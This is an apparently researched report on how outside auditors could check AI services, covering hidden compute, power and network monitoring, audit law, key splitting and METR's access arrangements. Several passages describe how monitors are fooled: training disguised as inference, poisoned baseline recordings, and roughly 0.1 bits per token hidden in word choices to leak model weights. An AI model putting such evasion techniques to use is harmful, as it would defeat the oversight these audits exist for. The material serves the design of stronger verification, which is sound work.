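Multi-party computation could also spread the risk across enclaves. If enclaves from different chip makers each hold a share of the notes instead of a full copy, a thief has to break into all of them, or most of them if the enclaves use a faster protocol. Running the assistant this way would be slow because the enclaves have to exchange messages, but the three hospitals could use it to total their dangerous replies each week.

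## How would an auditor know that nothing runs out of sight?

An attestation covers one machine and a cryptographic proof covers one reply, so neither shows an auditor what else the AI company is running. Gloria Z calls this a "gaping hole". The company's hypervisor can start a second confidential virtual machine beside the one the auditor checked, with a different model or no monitoring. The isolation that protects the hospital's notes also hides the second machine, because neither virtual machine can inspect the other.

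A *positive finding* is evidence that a particular piece of work ran as agreed, while a *negative finding* is evidence that nothing else ran. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes a signed record for each grant application that provides only a positive finding. The record links the application to the approved model, the scoring rubric, the result and the time, so an appeal board can check that nobody swapped any of them. But an agency could score the same application five times and keep only the record with the lowest mark, and that record would pass every check. If the enclave numbered its runs, the board would notice the four missing records, unless the agency had done those runs in another enclave.

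An audit is *complete* if it covers everything the company runs, not only what the company declares. Gloria Z lists completeness as one of three things to check about a company's declarations, along with whether they are accurate and whether the declared work follows the rules. Enclaves help with the other two, but Gloria Z counts completeness among the problems with no settled design.

### Declaring every run and checking some

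Most of the research on completeness is meant for a future treaty on AI. It borrows from nuclear inspection, in which countries declare their facilities and materials to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

An AI company would declare each piece of work its chips do. For the hospital's assistant, an entry might record which server ran which model on which prompt at 10:14, and what reply it produced. The auditor receives only hashes of the prompt, the reply and the model, so no patient's note leaves the company. The hashes serve as commitments, so the company can't rewrite an entry later.

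The auditor then picks entries at random. The company puts the original data into a protected environment, such as an enclave set up like the live system. Software there checks the data against the hashes and reruns the work. A different result suggests that the company named the wrong model or declared work that never happened, perhaps to hide what a chip was actually doing.

A fairly small number of checks is enough to catch widespread cheating. If a share *f* of the declared runs break the rules, one random check misses them with probability 1 − *f*. The probability that *n* independent checks all miss them is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

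| Declared runs that break the rules | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 96% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 27% |

The formula doesn't include the total number of runs, so 300 checks work as well for ten million runs as for ten thousand. But a single forbidden training run among millions of short conversations would be easy to miss. The auditor can address this by sampling hours of chip time instead of entries, so that a run that used 1% of the chip time has a 1% chance of being picked in each check.

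The formula assumes that a check always detects a bad run, and it applies only to declared runs. If the company never declares a run, the auditor has no entry to pick for it, so every check could pass while the run continued.

### A hidden one per cent

Gloria Z, writing as a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated what a company could do with a small undeclared share of its chips. The estimate uses a limit from MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that number.

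A data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, does 10¹⁹ a second in total. If one per cent of the GPUs were hidden, they would do 10¹⁷ a second and reach 10²⁴ operations in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, which Gloria Z rounds to 100.

Training rarely uses a chip's full speed, and at 40% of it the hidden run would take about 290 days. But at full speed, a hidden 1% of a data centre with 200,000 GPUs would finish the run in less than six days. The draft treaty also bans further training of existing models above 10²³ operations, which the smaller data centre's hidden 1% would reach in under 12 days at full speed. Accounting for 99% of the chips' time may therefore not be enough for a treaty.

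*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one way to look for the missing share, called *compute accounting*. The auditor adds up the company's declared and verified work, then compares the total with what the chips could have done. If too little capacity is left over for a forbidden run, the auditor can rule one out. The total is hard to calculate precisely because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run declared at 10²⁵ operations might have used 1.5 × 10²⁵, and that gap alone is far bigger than 1%.

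The auditor can also test what is in a chip's memory. Gloria Z describes having a GPU run a quick calculation on data that the company claims is there, such as part of the assistant's weights. A GPU that had to fetch the data from elsewhere would return the result too late. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that an auditor might also confirm that random data fills most of a cluster's memory. This would leave no room for a second large model, but it would also leave none for the hospital's assistant, so it only suits machines that are supposed to be idle.

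### Measuring the electricity

GPUs report their own power use, but the company controls the software that reads those reports. An auditor can avoid this problem by clamping a sensor around the power cable.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used software to distinguish training, inference (a model answering prompts) and non-AI work from five seconds of measurements on one NVIDIA H200 GPU. It was 97% accurate, even for models it had no recordings of. Training is recognizable because the GPU's power draw drops briefly each time the system updates the model's weights. Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as inference. The best disguise updated only a small set of added weights and ran ordinary inference between updates. Software prepared for other disguises caught this one between 48% and 88% of the time, and adding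 a rule to detect the power drop raised that to at least 98%.

An auditor can't expect to anticipate every disguise. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) therefore tests a method that records only the permitted work and treats anything that looks different as suspicious. On one H200, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but the same rate across 10,000 GPUs would mean about 27,000 false alarms a day. Even a correct alarm shows only that undeclared work ran, which might be an innocent test.

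The company could also corrupt the recording of permitted work. In one experiment, Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm's threshold. The monitor then missed one kind of hidden training completely. It raised no alarms on permitted work either, so it seemed to be working well. Kimpson advises auditors to watch the company make the recordings, then test the monitor with training disguised to look as much like the permitted work as possible.

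A real data centre might have one meter for the whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated such a meter. Large training runs switch between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the meter can pick up that rhythm. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs. The best disguise varied the amount of work in each step, but the meter still detected at least 87% of those runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, this disguise also took 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model. However, the simulated training run accounted for 90% of the AI work's peak power, and the simulation treated smaller training runs, at a little over 1% each, as normal background. The results therefore give no reason to think the meter would detect a hidden run using only 1% of that power.

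Power readings also don't reliably show how much work the chips have done. Even in a single number format, an operation on some data takes twice as much energy as the same operation on other data. A company can do its declared work with data that takes less energy and use the energy saved for something else. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, hid work equal to 41% of an A100 GPU's capacity this way without raising its total energy use. They calculated that in the worst case a power reading could fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format.

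Rerunning the declared work on the auditor's own hardware would lower that limit to 34%, and adding all the other restrictions would lower it to 5.9%. But rerunning helps only if the auditor knows the chip's clock speed, which no auditor can yet measure independently. Even 5.9% is about six times the share in Gloria Z's estimate.

### Watching the cables without a chip that both sides trust

A company gains little from a hidden model if its results never leave the building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore proposes *network taps*, devices that copy some of the data passing through a cable. Taps beside the AI chips could log random samples of everything going in and out, including the programs the chips run. The auditor would check whether the samples are consistent with the work the company declared.

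The tap reads the company's data, and neither the company nor the auditor would trust a tap the other had built. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, designed for rival countries, that needs no chip trusted by both sides. Each side relies on its own processors and watches the other's through *optical splitters*, simple parts with no electronics that send a copy of the light in one fibre down a second fibre.

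The device sits on every connection between the data centre and the outside world. When a reply leaves, the device does the following:

1. It overwrites the parts of each packet's address label that could carry a secret message. The replacement values come from random numbers that both sides supply. Each side commits to its number before seeing the other's, so neither controls the result.
2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a message.
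3. The auditor's processor hashes the contents and sends the auditor only the hash. Through a splitter, the company sees exactly what the auditor receives and can check that it is the correct hash and nothing more.

Later, the auditor picks hashes at random. The company must produce the matching data in a secure facility and show that its declared work accounts for that data. Instead of relying on a shared chip, each side could bring its own computers to the facility and rerun the work on them, and only a result that matched on both sets could leave.

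If the auditor has only declarations, a negative finding depends on which runs the company lets the auditor sample. Taps let the auditor sample everything that crosses the cable, so an undeclared reply would have a hash that no declared work could explain.

The design still has a large leak. Rounding can make a rerun differ from the original by a few words, so the check has to tolerate small mismatches. A company could hide a message in those word choices. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that it could hide about 0.1 bits per token this way. At that rate, a data centre with 200,000 GPUs at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the model's calculations exactly repeatable would close the leak. DeepSeek has published software that does this, apparently with little loss of speed.

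Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but nobody has built one. The system also depends on guards and inspections to make sure data can't leave another way, such as through a hidden radio or signals sent along the power lines.

The company has to keep the data behind every hash for as long as the auditor might ask for it, which rules out zero data retention. For a hospital, that would be a serious drawback. If the notes were sent encrypted, the device could hash the encrypted text and the hospital could keep the keys, but the hospital would then have to help with every check of its traffic.

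### Sending someone to look

An auditor with wide access can find things that no sampling scheme covers. Someone who reads the job schedules, talks to engineers and walks among the servers might notice a second version of the assistant that the company never mentioned. The evaluator METR has already placed a tester inside Anthropic.

A visit that finds nothing hidden covers only that day, so the auditor has to return. The formula for random checks applies here too. If a company runs a hidden system on one day in ten, and a visitor would recognise it when it was running, 12 unannounced visits a year have about a 72% chance of finding it. If the auditor announces a visit, the company can switch the system off beforehand. Enclaves and taps can be used for monitoring between visits.

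Combining methods makes cheating harder, because the company has to make its declarations, power readings and network traffic all fit the same false account, and also deceive visitors who can arrive without warning.

### When completeness matters

A treaty on AI training needs strong evidence that no hidden training took place, because a single hidden run could defeat its purpose. Gloria Z points out that the cheater would be a government, which is far more capable than an AI service that cuts corners to save money. A government could build a secret data centre. Taps and meters can't detect training at a site inspectors don't know about, so inspectors would have to track the chips from the factory.

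The hospital's contract requires much less. The hospital's software sends notes only to machines whose attestation it has checked, so another machine in the building doesn't harm the hospital unless the notes reach it. The company could be training a secret model next door without breaking any promise to the hospital.

The hospital needs to know that the audit covers all its requests, and it can check this by counting them. If its doctors sent 10,000 requests in a week and the auditor's enclave reports reading 9,400, the company has to explain the other 600. Measuring electricity use would help little here, because a copy of the assistant without its safety filter would still answer prompts and would probably draw power in much the same way.

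A health regulator that wanted to know how often the assistant gave dangerous advice nationwide would need more than one hospital's count. It could require every hospital to report how many requests it sent, then compare the sum with the total the company submitted for audit.

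## What legal rights of access do outside auditors have?

A health regulator could demand those counts only if a law gave it the power. Most technical designs for an audit also depend on the AI company cooperating voluntarily, because it has to submit its weights, run the agreed software or let the auditor in. A few laws require companies to cooperate, but as of December 2026, none gives the hospital's auditor a general right to test the assistant or read what it has told doctors.

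| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who may look | At what | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Powers to test models began on 2 August 2026 | The European Commission and experts it appoints | Documents, source code, weights, hosting systems | Experts must protect business secrets and keep security protocols |
| EU Digital Services Act, yearly audits | In force | An auditor the platform hires | Data, premises and staff of very large platforms and search engines | Professional secrecy, which continues after the audit |
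| EU Digital Services Act, research access | Open for non-public data since 29 October 2025 | Researchers vetted by a national regulator | Data needed to study risks to society | Terms set for each request |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | No outside auditor | Published safety documents only | Company may redact secrets |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | No outside auditor | Published safety documents only | Company may redact secrets |
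| Illinois SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | An auditor the developer hires | Material needed to check the developer's safety practices | Developer may ban copying and insist on review at its offices |

### The European Commission's power to test models

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind most assistants. Article 91 lets the Commission request a provider's technical documents and other information. The European Commission's *Article 92*, as amended up to 27 July 2026, lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself if these don't settle whether the provider is complying, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. This power dates from 2 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

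Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, the European Commission can ask a company for access to its model's programming interface, source code and weights, and to the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while the model runs. The Commission can demand at least as much access as the company's employees have, and the company may not impose limits that seriously impede the evaluation.

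To keep test questions secret, the Commission can require the company to switch off any logging that could record its access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This is a legal counterpart to the double-blind test, but the prompts may still reach the company's servers as readable text, and the company could leave a log running. The Commission could check for one, since it can demand access to the hosting infrastructure. The regulation doesn't mention enclaves, but the Commission could probably require one, because it can specify the technical means and conditions of access.

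The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work, usually through a public call. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with an AI provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with one in at least the past 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, which is practical because many experienced evaluators have worked for AI companies. The provider can object to an expert, and the Commission can dismiss one who fails to protect confidential information.

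The hospital's auditor can't use these powers on its own. It would have to become one of the Commission's experts, and wrong painkiller doses at one hospital are unlikely to count as a risk across the EU. The regulation's list of what can be accessed is open-ended, but it doesn't mention users' conversations.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, calls for outside evaluators, whom the company chooses. Following the code is voluntary, but it helps a company show that it complies with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search properly and find nobody qualified. They also agree to give some outside evaluators free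 access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards.

The code protects test questions less than the Commission's power over logging does. It bars a company from training its model on the evaluators' test runs without permission, but lets the company store and analyse the results to assess risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both the code and California's law, lists third-party evaluations among the extra evidence OpenAI considers when deciding whether a model has become more dangerous.

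### What Europe already requires of social media

The Digital Services Act goes further, but its audit rules cover only online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each company must pay for an independent audit of these services at least once a year. The company must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions. The auditors can't have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, can't do the job for more than ten years in a row and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The company publishes the report with confidential parts removed. It still chooses its own auditor, so it can look for a lenient one.

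Article 40 gives researchers a route that doesn't depend on the company's choice:

1. A researcher applies to a national regulator, describing the data, the reason for needing it and the plan for protecting it.
2. The regulator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, has disclosed the project's funding and can keep the data secure.
3. The regulator sends the company a formal request. The company has 15 days to ask for a change, either because it doesn't have the data or because access would endanger security or trade secrets. It must then suggest another way to provide what the researcher needs.
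4. The researcher studies the data and publishes the results free of charge.

Detailed rules that took effect in October 2025 let the regulator require a *secure processing environment*, a controlled system in which researchers analyse data without taking it away. The operator of the environment must give each researcher their own account, log access and guard against copying. The environment could use an enclave, but the legal term also covers more ordinary arrangements.

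These environments mainly protect the data from the researcher. A platform that runs the environment itself may be able to watch the analysis, as Dailymotion could in its 2023 pilot. An AI audit would need to protect both the data from the auditor and the analysis from the AI company. The regulator's role as intermediary is more useful to copy. A health regulator with similar powers could vet the hospital's auditor, approve the questions and order the AI company to run them in an enclave.

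### American states

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an outside audit. Their requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are identical, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, according to DLA Piper's (2025) account of California's law. A developer could apparently satisfy that disclosure rule by truthfully reporting very little involvement.

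An August 2025 version of SB 53 had a section on independent audits, which appears in Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025). New York's RAISE Act began with an audit requirement, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that neither final law kept one. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that New York requires a single audit when a developer becomes large enough. The amended text published by the New York State Senate contains no such duty, but it does create a state office that can ask for more reports.

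Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. From 2028, the requirement will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the version both chambers passed also has rules on access and publication.

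The company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may ban copying or taking notes. Under these restrictions, an auditor could review a safety policy but would struggle to analyse a million log entries. The audit also covers only whether the developer follows the law's rules on catastrophic risk. The Act defines that as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through weapons, autonomous crimes or loss of control. Dangerous doses given to one patient at a time would fall outside that definition.

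TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the Illinois law would make private auditors reach "highly subjective" conclusions. That worry is fair when auditors judge whether a safety plan is adequate, but less so when they check whether a company did what its plan promised. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the law carries penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and that only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A hospital therefore couldn't sue under it.

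California has regulated AI auditors without requiring most AI companies to hire them. Two laws signed in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, set up a register of AI auditors and a voluntary state credential, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Companies have a reason to buy an audit because it can reduce their legal liability. The governor then ordered officials to speed up parts of the scheme and to consider placing accredited auditors inside leading AI companies. A separate law, SB 1119, does require independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

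Registered auditors will have to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. If those documents included patients' conversations, the audit would create a lasting store of sensitive text. An auditor that received only totals from an enclave would have much less sensitive data to protect.

### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a federal law on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and independent safety testing, and let the government block models it judged unsafe. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit such evaluators voluntarily.

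The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that an earlier Anthropic plan, from June, would require companies to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and that a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. Neither Illinois law nor the Digital Services Act prevents such shopping.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to hold back smaller rivals. In an Axios article republished as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks argues that big laboratories can afford the fixed costs of compliance, but businesses with many small custom models can't. A revenue threshold like Illinois's would resolve much of this objection for start-ups, but it would also leave small models unaudited, including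 downloadable ones whose safeguards users can remove.

Other critics doubt that the audits would be strict enough. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, say nobody yet knows how to determine reliably what a model might do in future. They therefore warn of "safety-washing", in which companies carry on dangerously with a stamp of approval. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports independent audits, but argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) that a company could easily game its risk reports. He also says laboratories haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, because they also want to protect their intellectual property. Lilian Edwards, a law professor quoted in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, called embedding evaluators among staff "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

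The Sacks objection concerns who pays, and a legislature can change that. The doubts about strictness seem harder to answer, because a right of access doesn't tell an auditor what to look for. "Employee-like access" is also an awkward standard for protecting content. It lets evaluators read users' conversations if employees can, and if an enclave keeps employees out, evaluators would need a separate right to have agreed questions answered inside it.

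### When a company may show conversations to an auditor

Privacy law can prevent an audit that everyone involved wants. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the hospital is the *controller*, which decides why and how to use patients' data. The AI company is normally its *processor* and may use the data only on the hospital's documented instructions, so it can't show the notes to an auditor it has chosen itself.

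The hospital can send an auditor, however. Article 28 of the GDPR requires its contract with the company to allow audits and inspections by the hospital or an auditor it appoints. This is probably the strongest right the hospital already has, but it covers how the company handles the notes, not whether the assistant's advice is sound. For a medical audit, the hospital would need its own legal basis, and health data need an additional justification, such as the management of health services by people bound to secrecy. The hospital must also share no more than the purpose requires, so sharing 10,000 full conversations would be hard to justify if a count would do.

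For a consumer chatbot, the company is usually the data controller, so it has to find the legal basis for letting auditors see chats. It might claim a legitimate interest in an outside safety check. That isn't enough for health data, and the company can't easily tell in advance which chats mention an illness.

Similarly, American hospitals can give an auditor records without asking each patient, because HIPAA's privacy rules count auditing among a hospital's normal operations. The auditor has to sign a contract to protect the records and should receive only the minimum necessary. Outside healthcare, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts companies that offer communication or remote computing services to the public from disclosing the contents of users' communications. Its exceptions include consent and disclosures needed to provide the service, but none is specifically for independent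 audits. How far the law covers chatbots is uncertain, so consent is the safest basis for giving auditors access.

Europe's ePrivacy Directive separately protects the confidentiality of messages between people. A question typed to a model probably isn't such a message. But if a user asks an assistant to summarise a group chat, the prompt contains messages from people who never agreed to an audit.

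The GDPR still applies when the audit runs in an enclave. Its definition of processing includes automated analysis, so a model that reads patients' notes is processing personal data even if no person sees them. The hospital still needs a legal basis, and the company still needs the hospital's instructions. But the auditor receives only an answer such as "more than ten dangerous replies this week", which is probably not personal data because it identifies nobody.

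The EU Court of Justice's September 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB* gives this argument some support. A European agency had collected people's comments and sent them to an outside firm, labelled with codes instead of names. The court held that such data might not be personal data for a recipient that cannot realistically identify the people. It also held that the agency still had to tell those people who would receive their comments. An enclave makes it easier to show that an audit is proportionate, but it doesn't let a hospital keep the audit secret. If the auditor asks whether a known patient takes HIV medicine, even a yes-or-no answer is personal data.

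Under the Stored Communications Act, a company could argue that it has disclosed no contents if only a total leaves the enclave. This reading is reasonable, but relying on it is legally riskier than getting users' consent.

### What a court can order

Confidentiality duties don't stop a court from demanding evidence. In November 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to The New York Times and other publishers suing it over copyright. OpenAI had offered to search the conversations itself and produce only the relevant ones. Wang rejected that, and in January 2026 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her order. The users weren't parties to the lawsuit, and most of their conversations had nothing to do with it. A protective order limits who can read the conversations and how they can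 be used.

OpenAI's offer would have released less text, but its opponents would have had to trust OpenAI's search. It would be easier to trust a neutral expert who ran a search in an enclave that both sides had agreed on. But a judge doesn't have to accept a count in place of the conversations if their text is relevant evidence.

Courts can also order a company to preserve conversations it was about to delete. In May 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs, including those users had asked it to erase. The order didn't cover business customers with zero data retention, and OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended that September. A similar order would be harder to apply to a stateless enclave, because saving conversations would require new software, which would have to appear in the transparency log.

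A litigant could instead direct the demand to the hospital, which has its own readable copies. But the hospital would know about the demand and could contest it on its patients' behalf.

### Writing access into the contract

For now, the hospital's auditor will get most of its access through the hospital's contract with the AI company. The contract needs at least the following clauses, several of which can be modeled on the European and Illinois laws.

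| Clause | What the hospital could ask for |
|---|---|
| Scope | Tests of the assistant's medical advice as well as checks of data handling, covering the model, system prompts, filters and connected tools |
| Choice of auditor | The hospital chooses, the company can object only to a conflict of interest or poor security, and no fee depends on the result |
| Notice | A fixed period for planned audits, but none for test prompts sent through the ordinary service or for checks after a serious incident |
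| Access to logs | Attestations, request counts, software versions and records of staff access, with patients' text staying in an enclave or at the hospital |
| Access to code | The right to read and rebuild the software that handles notes, and to inspect closed parts in confidence |
| Secrecy of tests | No logging of the auditor's questions beyond what the service needs to answer them, and no training on them |
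| Changes | Warning before the company changes the model or its instructions, and a right to test again |
| Publication | The auditor can publish its findings after a short review in which the company can remove secrets but not criticism |
| Remedies | Deadlines for repairs, a right to suspend the service, refunds, and an end to the contract without penalty if the company blocks an audit |

The remedies matter most if the company refuses to cooperate. A hospital that has built its daily work around an assistant may be reluctant to end the contract, so a right to withhold part of the fee could be more useful than a right to end it. Small hospitals may be unable to negotiate any of these terms alone, but a national health service or a group of hospitals buying together might succeed.

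The contract must also cover the operator's suppliers. An AI company that rents its servers can't grant access to a building it doesn't own, so it needs matching terms with its cloud host. Otherwise the auditor could have a valid right to inspect the machines but be unable to enter the data centre.

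## How can institutions divide running, seeing and checking?

A contract can give the hospital's auditor the right to inspect, but the AI company still runs the machines, changes the software and decides who reads a flagged conversation. *Separation of duties* means dividing such powers so that nobody can misuse them alone. For example, in an accounts office, one clerk approves an invoice and another pays it, so a dishonest clerk would need the other's help to steal.

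The hospital could divide control of its assistant like this:

| Power | Who could hold it | What the holder should not also have |
|---|---|---|
| Running the machines | The AI company or its cloud host | The keys, because it could then read every stored conversation |
| Changing the software | The AI company, with the auditor's signature on each version | Final approval, because it could add code that copies notes |
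| Holding the keys | Three parties, each with a share | Enough shares to decrypt alone |
| Reading flagged conversations | Doctors bound by medical secrecy | The final say on publication, because a careless example could identify a patient |
| Judging them | A medical panel chosen by the auditor | A job at the AI company, which would be marking its own work |
| Publishing the results | The auditor | A fee that depends on the result |

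Requiring the auditor's signature slows the service down. If someone finds a security hole on a Saturday night, the company can't wait until Monday to fix it. The contract could let the company install an emergency fix without the signature, as long as it records the fix in the transparency log and the auditor reviews it within a few days.

### A key that needs two people

Suppose the hospital's stored conversations are encrypted, and the operator, the auditor and a third custodian, perhaps a medical college, each hold a share of the decryption key. Any two shares are enough to use the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a key this way in 1979.

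A key of 42 can be split among three institutions using a straight line that starts at a height of 42 and falls by 13 with each step. The operator gets the line's height after one step (29), the auditor its height after two (16) and the custodian its height after three (3). Two points determine a straight line, so any two institutions can recover the key. The operator and the auditor, for example, see that the line falls by 13 between their points, so they add 13 to 29 and get 42. The auditor alone knows only that the line is at 16 after two steps, and such a line could have started at any height. Real keys are much longer, and real schemes keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key.

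*Threshold decryption* lets two parties decrypt a flagged conversation without anyone assembling the key. Each party applies its share of the key to that conversation, and the partial results combine into readable text. If the parties instead combined their shares on a laptop, whoever owned the laptop could keep the key and open every other conversation. The three parties can also create the key jointly, so that nobody has a full copy at the start.

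Any two of them could collude, though. The operator and the auditor are the most likely to if the operator pays the auditor. The operator and the custodian might collude if the custodian depends on the operator for business, which is a reason not to choose the operator's cloud host as custodian. The auditor and the custodian could open conversations against the operator's wishes. That is useful if the operator is under suspicion, but they would need the encrypted files, which the operator normally stores, so the hospital should keep a copy of them.

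If one party refuses to help, the other two can still decrypt the records. Requiring all three shares would stop two parties from colluding to read them, but it would also let any one party block an investigation, and losing one share would make the records permanently unreadable. If any two shares are enough, the hospital has to accept that two outsiders could open its patients' notes without asking. It could prevent this by adding its own layer of encryption, but it could then veto investigations of its own staff. A court with power over any two of the parties could also order them to decrypt the records, so it matters which countries the parties are in.

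The split key protects only stored text, so the live service still needs an enclave.

### Microsoft's German trustee

Microsoft once divided these powers across a whole cloud service. In 2015 it announced data centres in Frankfurt and Magdeburg for customers who worried that American authorities might demand their data. T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, became the *data trustee* and controlled access to customers' data. Microsoft supplied the technology, but its engineers could reach the data only if T-Systems or the customer allowed it. T-Systems granted access for a particular task and a limited time, and supervised the work.

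Customers paid up to about a quarter more for the German cloud than for Microsoft's ordinary cloud, yet some features arrived late or not at all because it was separate from Microsoft's worldwide network. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in 2018, saying that customers' needs had changed, and closed the service in October 2021. It offered customers new German data centres that it ran itself, without a trustee.

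The service seems to have failed for commercial reasons, not because T-Systems gave anyone unauthorized access. Delays would probably harm an AI service more than they harmed a cloud service, because AI companies now release new models every few weeks. If a hospital's trustee took three months to approve each model, the hospital would always be using an old one.

### TikTok and Oracle

Project Texas, TikTok's plan for its American users' data, had to protect that data from the company that wrote the software. TikTok began routing these users' traffic to Oracle's cloud in 2022 and set up a separate subsidiary to control access to their data. Oracle was to inspect the source code, compile the app and monitor outgoing data. TikTok put the cost at $1.5 billion in 2023 and later at more than $2 billion.

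The separation did not always hold. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2024 that managers sometimes told the subsidiary's staff to share data with colleagues at TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, outside the official channels. The American government also doubted that anyone could check the software. It told a court that the source code had about two billion lines and that Oracle would need three years to review it, by which time TikTok would have changed much of it.

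Congress passed a law in April 2024 that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or close it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. A year later the business passed to a joint venture. Oracle remains responsible for checking the security of the data and code, but it now also owns 15% of the venture.

Both cases suggest that the part outsiders must check should be small. Oracle had to review an entire social network, while the hospital's auditor needs to review only the code that handles patients' notes.

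### What METR may see and say

AI auditors now mainly negotiate access with companies, without shared keys or trustees. The best-documented example is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. They also supplied non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its secrets could be published. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

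The companies still had a lot of power. Any of them could have left without explanation before approving the use of its information. They could also redact or anonymise non-public details, and METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions.

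Those terms were better than usual. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR also placed a researcher inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, to test the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). An Anthropic employee had started this collaboration separately from the risk report.

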